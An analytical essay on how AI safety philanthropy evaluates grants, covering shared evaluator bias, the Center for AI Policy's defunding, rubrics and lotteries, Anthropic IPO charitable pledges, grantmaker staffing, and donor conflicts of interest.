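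A group that cannot get money from one funder may still find it elsewhere, as SaferAI and Lightcone Infrastructure did from regrantors. The academics in the Alignment Project also look different from the groups in the table. Someone could test this properly by matching all 60 awards against Manifund's grants database. It would be more useful still to know which projects several funders had rejected, and whether each funder had investigated them separately.

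The evaluators overlap too. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, advises the Alignment Project, and Redwood and AISI both supplied mentors for MATS's summer cohort. Some of the researchers who chose among 800 alignment proposals now work at Resolution, which says it may make regrants of its own. People who know the field well will naturally do several of these jobs, and their knowledge is part of what funders pay for. But if they share a mistaken view of which research matters, an applicant could meet the same objection at every funder.

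In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that comparative advantage, culture and some groupthink had led AI companies to explore a narrow range of safety strategies. He hoped independent organisations would try others. They can do so only if somebody funds approaches the leading evaluators do not favour.

Raising money from more donors does not solve this if they all take the same advice. A group might receive a quarter of its income from Good Ventures and the rest from six people whom Coefficient advises. Its funding would look diverse, but if Coefficient lost confidence in the group, all seven donors might stop giving at once. The group would be safer with six donors if one of them relied on a different evaluator.

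Rejected applicants can have few alternatives. The Alignment Project turned down about 700 proposals at the first stage without individual feedback. It invited applicants to revise their work for future rounds, but ran no similar round in 2026. Some applicants could have approached Coefficient or Lightcone Commons, but those evaluators would have had to assess the proposals from scratch, without AISI's notes.

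AISI could have offered those notes, with the applicants' permission, to any funder willing to make its own decision. Irving did part of this in his November appeal by telling other funders that about 100 promising projects needed money, but the new partners mostly joined AISI's fund rather than running separate reviews. The fund's guidance allowed each partner to score applications by its own criteria, so a partner could in principle have backed a project that the others disliked, though AISI has not said whether any did.

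## Who is missed: the Center for AI Policy and fields without a specialist evaluator

By May 2025, eight funders had turned down the Center for AI Policy, a small group in Washington that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. It closed within weeks. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported that some donors preferred other groups, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding.

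In a series of posts that spring and summer, Green-Lowe argued that AI safety grantmakers are poor judges of political work because nearly all of them have similar backgrounds. This complaint is not about a staff shortage, and hiring more people with the same backgrounds would not address it. Grantmakers who all know the same subjects may study a good proposal for months and still not see its value.

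### Two years in Washington

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center in June 2023. It later hired people who had worked on Capitol Hill for a decade or more, and had ten staff by January 2025. By Green-Lowe's count, the Center held 20 events and 406 meetings with Congressional offices in under two years. It also wrote a model law that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a release if an audit was inadequate.

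Three Congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe would not name the offices, because that would break Washington custom, and none of the bills passed. An evaluator without contacts in Congress would therefore have had trouble checking the Center's best evidence.

The Center for AI Policy said its money came mainly from individual donors, several of whom made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It also received seed money through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn. In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee but only one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year.

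In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. It needed $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it more than once but could not easily have funded it alone, since the Center's budget was about 8% of the $19 million recommended in the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

Donors who give six figures after half an hour are mostly relying on reputation, and they may stop giving just as quickly when the reputation changes. One reader suspected that donors had done this when Thomas Larsen, a well-connected co-founder, left in spring 2024. Green-Lowe agreed that funders had made too much of Larsen's departure. He thought Larsen had left partly because political change was harder than expected and the work did not suit his skills.

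A former employee later gave a less flattering account, saying the Center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. He also said that its staff disagreed about strategy and that two of the founding team left early. After talking to people who knew the funders, he gave these mistakes more weight than before, though he still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high. A grantmaker with years of lobbying experience might also have turned the Center down.

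### The reasons funders gave

Green-Lowe published or described several of the replies.

| Who replied | Reason given | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Below an especially high bar for lobbying groups; doubts about the Center's political skill | High funding bar |
| Longview Philanthropy | More promising policy groups than its donors could fund | Too little money |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No specific reason; too many applications to give feedback | Possibly too few staff |
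| One Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender | Not a Washington insider, so mostly deferred to people who were | Missing expertise |
| Another recommender | More excellent US policy groups than money | Too little money |

The Center is a weak example of a group that missed out on funding because nobody had time to evaluate it. Open Philanthropy corresponded with it for months and came to think its lobbying record was better than it had first believed, though still not good enough. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, is a better example. It blamed some of its financial problems on the limited depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and on having no chance to answer the funder's doubts.

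Tax law also made the Center harder to fund. It was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations and company giving schemes cannot fund such groups, and Open Philanthropy mentioned the Center's tax status in its refusal. A new grantmaker could not have removed this obstacle, even with extensive political experience.

### A census of grantmakers

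Green-Lowe then read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the staff who handled AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, focusing on policy staff where he could identify them. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience persuading others to take a position.

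He found one clear expert, five close calls and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each close call as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one:

1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5 experts

He counted researchers in a similar way. Fifteen people had mainly research backgrounds, the close calls added 2.5, and three of the people with a little political experience added 1.5. That made 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every advocacy expert.

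The ratio depends heavily on the five close calls:

| How to count the close calls | Advocacy experts | Researchers | Researchers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each, as Green-Lowe did | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| All as advocacy experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| All as researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, so the imbalance is probably real even if the 3.8 figure is unreliable. But Green-Lowe classified everyone himself, and he counted some recent graduates as researchers. His close calls also included unfilled jobs at Longview. He left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders and the outside political advisers most of the funders consult. He had heard that many of these advisers were new to Washington, and he thought grantmakers could easily ignore them.

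Green-Lowe also looked for experience at charitable foundations outside effective altruism. He found six people who had worked at mainstream nonprofits, but none who seemed to have made grants there. Carl Robichaud of Longview had spent ten years on nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large American foundation. He did not work on AI, but Longview's AI team could consult him.

The census cannot show that grantmakers' backgrounds caused their decisions, because a funder that believes in research will both hire researchers and fund research, even if its staff judge every proposal fairly. Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, soon after refusing to fund the Center, and Longview was advertising for a policy specialist by June. If Green-Lowe is right, both funders' spending on advocacy should have grown since then, or at least gone to different advocacy. Neither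 seems to have published figures that would show whether this happened.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe's other count covered people working on AI governance in the United States. He used websites and job titles to estimate that there were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out technical researchers, government employees and people who mainly run training or conferences. He also left out the Center's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1.

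Some researchers also lobby. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professionals, which lowers the ratio to about 2.8. He made many quick judgements about who belonged in which group and shared his list only privately, so they are hard to check. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats the 3.6 figure as if it described all of American AI safety, although the count covered only governance.

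He thought the ratio should be reversed, because AI policy research helps only when somebody persuades lawmakers to use it. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor can be very useful to a thousand builders, but five surveyors and one builder will not produce many houses.

The comparison works best for research meant for Congress. AI companies, regulators and other governments can use policy research without an American lobbyist to explain it, and a lobbyist promoting a badly designed law could do lasting damage. Headcounts are also weak evidence of what one more person would achieve. Still, the comparison suggests that research-minded grantmakers could easily make the mistake of rejecting a second lobbying group as a duplicate. A second paper with the same finding may add little, but lawmakers often need to hear the same argument many times from different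 groups before they accept it.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had earlier given a different explanation for one kind of policy work. His team had spent years looking for right-of-centre policy groups that could reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but had found only a few above its bar. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such groups despite Good Ventures' restrictions. He also wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, which may help explain why a group that lobbied openly for strong laws did not impress his team.

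A critic replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do good right-of-centre work. It is hard to tell from outside which account is right, because a team with few conservative contacts would find few conservative projects whether or not many existed. A fairly cheap test would be to hire someone who had spent a career among Republican staffers and have them search for a year.

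### What a specialist changes

Jake Mendel joined Open Philanthropy with knowledge of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and of mathematical theory about how AI systems learn. A colleague on the technical team wrote in late 2025 that without Mendel, the funder would have made fewer and less useful grants in these two fields. Mendel had funded dozens of projects, many by capable people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

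The colleague's larger point was that a new grantmaker can take charge of a neglected field, where the best projects may be much better than the last few grants in a familiar one. If so, counting grantmakers understates the value of hiring someone who covers a different field. New hires opening up new fields may be another reason grants could triple along with headcount without an obvious fall in quality.

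This is a colleague's praise in a discussion meant to attract applicants, and it includes no figures by field. The team could compare how its interpretability and theory grants changed after Mendel joined with how its grants changed in fields where no specialist arrived. It would also have to account for the effect of the 2025 open call.

A critic thought Coefficient Giving was overlooking good theoretical work on alignment, even with Mendel on the team. After three calls with the organisation, the critic concluded that it was able to fund such work, but that most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest parts of the problem well enough to choose it. One more person with that understanding might double the amount of really well-directed money.

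The critic partly blamed the way funders learn about a field. Most people who explain theory to Coefficient want a grant, so its staff have reason to discount what they hear. Many theorists are also bad at making the case for experimental work in terms its supporters would accept, which makes them less convincing to grantmakers who favour experiments.

But the critic wanted a grantmaker who shared the theorists' view of the problem and would hold to it when colleagues disagreed. Such a person would probably both recognise good theory more often and like theory more than it deserves. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found evidence of both effects in reviews of medical research grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better at judging applications close to their own work, but also more favourable to them. On balance, the gain from expertise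 slightly outweighed the harm from bias.

But specialists can also be harsher on their own field. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to medical research proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. They also marked down very novel proposals. The first finding counts against a simple version of Green-Lowe's argument, in which researchers fund research because it feels familiar, but the second supports his worry that evaluators undervalue what is new to them.

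### Would a scoring rubric help?

Apart from hiring, Green-Lowe's main remedy was a written rubric that gives each proposal points for specific achievements. He had spent five years helping about 30 American counties choose which homelessness services to fund, and federal law required such scores in that process. In one of his examples, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the staff could not measure, and everyone could see the results.

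Green-Lowe was exaggerating when he wrote that AI safety funders apply no formal criteria to most governance grants. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for its governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* also lists a clear plan for reducing risk and a good track record. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and at one point required an average of 2.9. Green-Lowe is right that none of these shows an applicant how many points each strength is worth. When he asked one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers about formal criteria, the manager doubted that any functional fund had them.

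Another grantmaker feared that groups would chase points. A lobbying group scored on meetings, for example, could fill its calendar with unimportant ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could override the total if they explained why. But somebody has to judge that quality. The Center spent roughly $2 million on 406 meetings, or about $5,000 each, but that figure doesn't show whether a meeting changed anyone's mind. A funder can check whether a flat exists, but the benefit of a safety law may not show for decades.

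A Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested comparing all projects by how many "micro-dooms" they prevent, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100. The manager later decided such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement. Green-Lowe answered that a rough number with honest error bars is better than none.

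Science funders have used written criteria for decades, and their reviewers still disagree a great deal. For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) sent 150 proposals to fresh reviewers after the US National Science Foundation had already decided on them. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. Coin tosses would have reversed about half, since the foundation had funded about half the proposals.

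*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found even less agreement. In the study, 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 applications using the NIH's criteria and nine-point scale. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different applications. The reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into numbers. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the study shows that reviewers could not consistently rank good proposals, but does not show whether they can tell good proposals from bad ones.

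Training can make people use a scale more consistently. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) tested a short training video on 75 public health professors. Those who watched it, including experienced reviewers, scored sample descriptions more accurately and agreed with each other more. But the correct scores came from the agency's own definitions, so the experiment does not show that the training would lead to better grants.

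Reviewers' scores partly predict how productive a grant will be. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, after controlling for the applicant's record and institution. In a later reanalysis, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) found that scores were a poor guide to productivity within the best fifth of applications. AI safety funders could probably use a rubric to remove weak proposals and explain refusals, but it is unlikely to rank the strong ones reliably.

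Green-Lowe thought the cost of rubrics would be small. If overhead is about 12% of a foundation's grants, a funder giving $100 million a year to AI governance could spend 5% of that overhead, or $600,000 a year, on rubrics. This would pay for a couple of full-time staff, but a funder short of experienced people might prefer to have them investigate grants.

### Lotteries among acceptable proposals

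If reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals, a funder could reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual and possibly transformative medical research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of past applicants that received 126 replies, a 39% response rate. Of these respondents, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favor and 37% were against.

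Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. Any time saved therefore came mainly from reviewers, who no longer had to argue over close cases. The survey measured whether applicants accepted the lottery, not whether it chose better research, and applicants who had won money were more likely to support the lottery.

A lottery would also give a funder good evidence about its own judgement. Suppose the Alignment Project's panel had chosen 45 of its 101 shortlisted proposals and drawn the other 15 awards at random from the remaining 56. A few years later, AISI could have compared the 15 winners with the 41 proposals that lost the draw, and learned how much its grants had helped people of similar promise. It could also have checked whether the panel's 45 favourites did better than the 15 drawn at random.

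A lottery is less suitable for funding lobbying, because a careless group could turn lawmakers against the whole field. It can save time and reduce favouritism among the finalists, but evaluators still choose the finalists, so it wouldn't help a group they wrongly reject.

### More evaluators or different ones

A little algebra shows why numbers alone cannot correct a shared mistake. Let *q* be the true value of a proposal, *b* a bias that all the evaluators share, and *e* one evaluator's own error. That evaluator's score is:

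*q* + *b* + *e*

When several people score the proposal and the funder averages their scores, their separate errors tend to cancel out. If those errors are independent and typically about two points, the average of four scores will be off by about one point, and the average of sixteen by about half a point. But if everyone underrates political work by two points, the average will still be two points too low, however many people score the proposal. A rubric could reduce this shared error if it exposed the prejudice. If the same people wrote the prejudice into the rubric, evaluators would apply that prejudice more consistently.

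The same difference affects which projects a team funds. Suppose 100 good projects apply, 80 in fields the team knows and 20 in fields it doesn't. Each grantmaker can investigate ten a year, eight from the familiar fields and two from the unfamiliar ones. The grantmakers recognise 75% of the good projects they investigate in familiar fields but only 20% in unfamiliar ones, where a specialist would recognise 75%.

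| Team | Familiar projects funded | Unfamiliar projects funded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five similar grantmakers | 30 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 32 |
| Ten similar grantmakers | 60 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 64 |
| Eight similar grantmakers and two specialists | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever specialists are much better at spotting good projects in their own fields. Doubling a team of similar people doubles its grants, so the original team really was short of staff. But the larger team still misses 16 of the 20 unfamiliar projects after investigating all of them, and it records them as rejected on their merits. A funder could easily read those records as proof that the unfamiliar fields contained little worth funding.

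Specialists are harder to find. Muehlhauser wrote in the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that some of Coefficient's specialist jobs more or less require several years of experience. Part-time evaluators are easier to recruit, but Oliver Habryka told Green-Lowe that a funder still has to spend a lot of time assessing each one and gets only about a quarter of a full-time employee's work.

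Green-Lowe suggested dividing the job between experienced staff from ordinary foundations, who could examine budgets, management and targets, and part-time experts, who could judge the technical plans. That would widen the pool of recruits, since fewer would need to know AI safety well. The arrangement would probably work better for an established lobbying group than for a new theory of alignment, where the funding decision depends almost entirely on whether the idea is good.

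He also wanted funders to keep advertising jobs until they had hired at least ten experienced political advocates and ten people from mainstream philanthropy. Before hiring that many people, a funder could ask three veteran lobbyists from different parties, with no ties to the applicants, to judge 30 political proposals, including some it had accepted and some it had rejected. If they mostly agreed with the funder's decisions, it would have less reason to worry about its lack of political experience. If they agreed with each other but not with the funder, it would know which rejected proposals to reconsider.

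## Money from Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its seven co-founders and about half of its employees have promised charity stock worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price. AI safety funders together expected to spend about $1.85 billion in 2026, so even a small part of the stock could exceed everything the field's grantmakers now handle. But hardly any of it can move before spring 2027, and most will probably go to other causes.

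### What each donor promised

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 80% of about 1.69 billion | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million (estimate) | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match | More than 550 million | $46 billion | Presumably when employees give |

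The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain source of money from the listing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing with US regulators describes the pledge as a revocable statement of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at about $79 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. Its value rose over the following month because investors paid more for the shares, although the founders did not promise any more of them.

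Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns outright. Its board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline, apparently the offer price. The next 2% could be added at about $124.50 a share and would be roughly 340 million shares, worth $42 billion. The stock closed at $87.64 on 23 November. By 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, or near $120 (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*).

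When employees donate stock, Anthropic adds three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each from newer staff. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. The news site TechCrunch used that reserve to estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, at $95 a share. The true figure depends on who pledged. It would be only about $17 billion if every pledge earned the three-to-one match, and about $52 billion if every pledge earned the one-to-one match.

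Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The restriction lasts up to 180 days, so it should end by about mid-May. Many donors may then put their shares in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose charities later. The law does not require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year, so an employee could give away millions in May without any charity receiving money for years.

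### How much might reach AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown by cause. The Public Benefit Fund seems unlikely to support outside safety groups. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI.

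The founders could give to any cause. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave the danger of concentrated wealth as his main reason for the pledge. The US Treasury Secretary said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children.

Anthropic employees are probably the most likely donors, since some have close ties to effective altruism. But that movement also supports global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of mobile phones so it can pay many more people. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, has already been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

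Larger forecasts are even less specific to AI safety. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan noted that this forecast assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

Employees' pledges and the company match come to about $66 billion at the offer price. The annual amount for AI safety depends on what share donors choose to give it and how fast they spend:

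| Share given to AI safety | Spent over 5 years | Spent over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 billion a year | $0.3 billion a year |
| 10% | $1.3 billion a year | $0.7 billion a year |
| 20% | $2.6 billion a year | $1.3 billion a year |

The percentages are guesses, but most of these amounts would strain the present system. If the founders also gave AI safety a tenth of their pledge over ten years, they would add $1.1 billion a year.

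### How many grantmakers an extra billion needs

Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to move at least $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, each extra $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (March 2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people did this work and expected the field to soon direct more than $1 billion a year, perhaps several billion.

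The projection depends mostly on grant size. At 30 grants a year, a grantmaker would have to average $1 million per grant to move $30 million, and $3.3 million per grant to move $100 million. The table below assumes 1,200 grantmaking hours a year and uses guesses for how much longer a careful funder would spend on larger grants.

| Average grant | Hours per grant | Grants in $1 billion | Grantmakers needed |
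|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 13 | 20,000 | 217 |
| $500,000 | 25 | 2,000 | 42 |
| $2 million | 40 | 500 | 17 |
| $20 million | 200 | 50 | 8 |
| $100 million | 400 | 10 | 3 |

These numbers leave out time spent on rejected proposals and on looking for founders. If that takes half the working year, every figure in the last column doubles. Large grants would solve the staffing problem in theory, but the field would need ten organisations that could each use another $100 million a year, and it might have only a few.

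Some donors will not use grantmakers. If half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in the matching programme, they will have an average of about $25 million each to direct, including the match. That is close to what Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct in a year. The real amounts must be very uneven, and former employees may hold some of the money. Still, hundreds of busy people may soon be able to make grants as large as a foundation's. Those who give to groups they already know will need little help, but they will tend to choose the same groups.

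Funders that want more staff ready by May need to be recruiting already, because hiring takes months and new grantmakers then need time to learn the job. 80,000 Hours warned that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years.

Hiring early costs much less than waiting. At $250,000 each, 33 grantmakers would cost about $8 million a year. If money does 20% less good after a year's delay, holding back $1 billion for a year wastes the equivalent of $200 million. A funder could therefore justify hiring a year ahead even if it thought the money had only a 5% chance of arriving.

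Besides paying salaries, funders that hire good staff take them away from useful work elsewhere. In *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, Sharp described how funders with AI wealth were looking to hire skilled people from nonprofits and development organisations, at far higher pay than their employers could offer. A funder that hires a grantee's best manager gains an evaluator but leaves the grantee less able to spend a larger grant.

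### Separating the project from the person

Grant applicants usually have to work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and show that they are the right people to run it. Kim (2026) argued in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that few people are good at all three, and that funders should let different people do them. People could then contribute a good idea without leading an organisation, or manage a project without having thought of it. The evaluator would mainly have to decide whether a particular person could carry out an agreed plan.

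The Institute for Progress, the policy research group that Caleb Watney co-founded, already does something like this through its Launch Sequence. Anyone can propose a project to prepare the world for advanced AI, and they don't have to offer to run it. The institute pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for a shorter idea. It promises to work with the author on a detailed plan, introduce the author to funders and help find someone to lead the project.

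Those payments are small compared with the grants that might follow. If the institute published 100 proposals and ten became organisations, it would have paid authors $100,000 for each organisation. Staff time for editing plans and recruiting leaders would probably cost more. The programme at least shows that a policy group can run an open call for plans separately from a funder's call for applicants. A better test is how many of the plans get a capable leader and funding. Kim describes the method but doesn't give those results.

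Atlas Computing, Evan Miyazono's organisation, wants to make finding and planning projects a full-time job. Its field strategists would look for problems that no existing group considers its own, define a project and make it easy for someone else to take over. In July it was still recruiting for this work. One reader of Kim's essay had already applied, after years of pitching ideas and hoping others would pursue them. This suggests that some people outside the funders are willing to be strategists, but it is little evidence of whether they can find founders.

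A Coefficient employee objected that grantmakers there already develop strategies for the field, and that they learn which parts of a strategy work by making grants. A strategist who only writes plans would learn more slowly. The objection is strongest when a plan develops along with the person who will carry it out, as happened when Jake Mendel advised the founders of Theorem. The Alignment Project's use of separate sponsors and judges is some evidence for a milder version of Kim's proposal, but the original applicants remained in charge of their projects.

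Evaluating a plan separately from the person who would carry it out would probably suit clearly specified work, such as building a public database or running a training course. It would save little staff time in research that depends on one person's unusual idea.

### Training and shared applications

Kim was also helping BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, develop one on AI safety grantmaking, and in July was recruiting experienced grantmakers to help write it. A course could teach people how to check references and budgets and write a recommendation, but the judgement about people and research that funders say they cannot find would be harder to teach. The MATS fellows at Coefficient have a better chance of developing that judgement because they work on real investigations.

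BlueDot could test whether its course works by having trainees make recommendations on old proposals before and after the course, then asking funders to score them without knowing which were made before and which after. Counting graduates would measure demand for the course, but not whether more money had reached good projects. No results from such a test seem to have been published for either the course or the MATS placements.

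Shared application platforms are further along. Lightcone Commons has decided its first round of grants, and Manifund's *Trace* already lets donors look up which funders have supported a group. Both can prevent duplicated work, but someone still has to investigate each new applicant. With four rounds a year at the expected $20 million or so each, Lightcone Commons would distribute about $80 million, and it would have to grow about twelvefold to handle an extra $1 billion. Larger donations could provide much of that growth without many more evaluators, though the average grant would rise.

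### AI systems that help evaluate proposals

AI models can read hundreds of applications in minutes, compare budgets, summarise a researcher's past work and draft interview questions. They would save the most time at the first stage, where evaluators reject most applications.

The saving on a full investigation is smaller. Suppose a grantmaker spends 15 of 40 hours on reading and writing and 25 on talking to the applicant, references and experts. If AI cut the reading and writing to 5 hours, the grantmaker could complete a third more grants. Even if AI eliminated those hours entirely, the grantmaker could complete only 60% more. To save more time, the funder would have to let AI conduct some of the conversations or skip them.

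Much of the important information is also missing from the application. Few applicants will mention that they treated past colleagues badly. A former colleague might tell a grantmaker about it in private but be less willing to tell a machine.

Funders have mostly used automation for supporting tasks, such as Project Tailwind's filter and Manifund's ranking of its past grants. Neither example tests whether AI makes better funding decisions.

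A commenter on Chen's essay on open questions in grantmaking wrote that AI systems were now superhuman at forecasting. If so, funders could use them to predict whether an applicant will hire the planned staff or finish an experiment on time, then check the predictions a year later. They could start with old applications, including rejected ones, and give the model only what evaluators knew when they decided. The training data of recent models may include famous grantees' later success, so the test would be more convincing with obscure groups or new applications. Predictions about rejected projects that never went ahead would also be hard to score.

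Anthropic's own model might rank grant applications from groups that audit Anthropic. A funder could run the same applications through a competing developer's model and have a person investigate any that the two models rank differently.

### If AI share prices fall

Chen wrote those questions in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy, and about five people added comments. Chen asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, though generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was not especially low and would have guessed higher than Claude's estimate of 10%.

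A 10% chance of an 80% fall reduces the expected value of Anthropic's stock by only 8%. But a fall of that size from the offer price would leave the stock at $16.60 a share and shrink the $66 billion in employees' pledges and matches to about $13 billion. A tenth of that, spread over ten years, would be $130 million a year, which is still a useful sum. However, existing donors with AI investments might be cutting their grants at the same time, just after safety groups had hired staff expecting more funding.

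The commenters disagreed about how much a crash would matter. One suggested that money for AI safety would be worth much less afterwards. If AI progress had stalled, the most dangerous systems would probably be further off, and another commenter thought self-improving AI would be much less imminent. Chen pointed out that a crash could have other causes, such as the US government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival, in which case the money would disappear but the risk would remain. How a funder should prepare therefore depends on why it thinks prices might fall.

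Some Anthropic employees apparently expect a slowdown in AI to bring down the whole economy. If they are right, moving money from AI stocks into other shares would give limited protection. Donors could sell part of their stock as soon as the restrictions end and keep the proceeds in cash for grants already promised. They would miss any further rise in the price, but a safety group with a three-year grant could hire people without following the stock market. Donor-advised funds can delay giving, but they would be useful here if donors held cash in them and committed it to particular groups.

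### When the donor's company is the subject

A safety group that accepts Anthropic shares can sell them immediately. If it keeps $20 million worth and then successfully campaigns for a law that lowers the share price by 10%, it loses $2 million. Selling ends that conflict of interest, but the group may still hope for more gifts from people whose wealth depends on the company, so it might soften a critical report without anyone asking it to.

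The company match strengthens this dependence. When a long-serving employee's gift earns the three-to-one match, Anthropic supplies three-quarters of the total, though all of it may look like support from an independent individual. A group that audits Anthropic's models should therefore report the employee's gift and the match as separate sources of income.

Founders can also give away most of their wealth and keep their influence over the company. As Sataua reported, they will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a founder who gives away 98% of his or her shares can still have a say in how the group votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, which limits that control. But an organization that takes a large grant from a founder would still be funded by someone who helps run the company it examines.

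Existing funders have a similar problem. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares and uses them to pay for grants, its budget will rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but it separately gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That would have covered the Center for AI Policy's $1.6 million annual budget for 25 years. Even if Public First Action does good work, an AI company that funds advocates for regulation helps decide which proposals lawmakers hear most often.

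Many of Coefficient's grantees already try to get less than half of their income from any one source. To apply that rule sensibly, a group would need to count Anthropic's founders, employees and matching programme as one source. If 40 employees supplied 20% of its income, the matching programme 30% and a founder's foundation 10%, the group could list 42 donors while depending on Anthropic's share price for 60% of its income.
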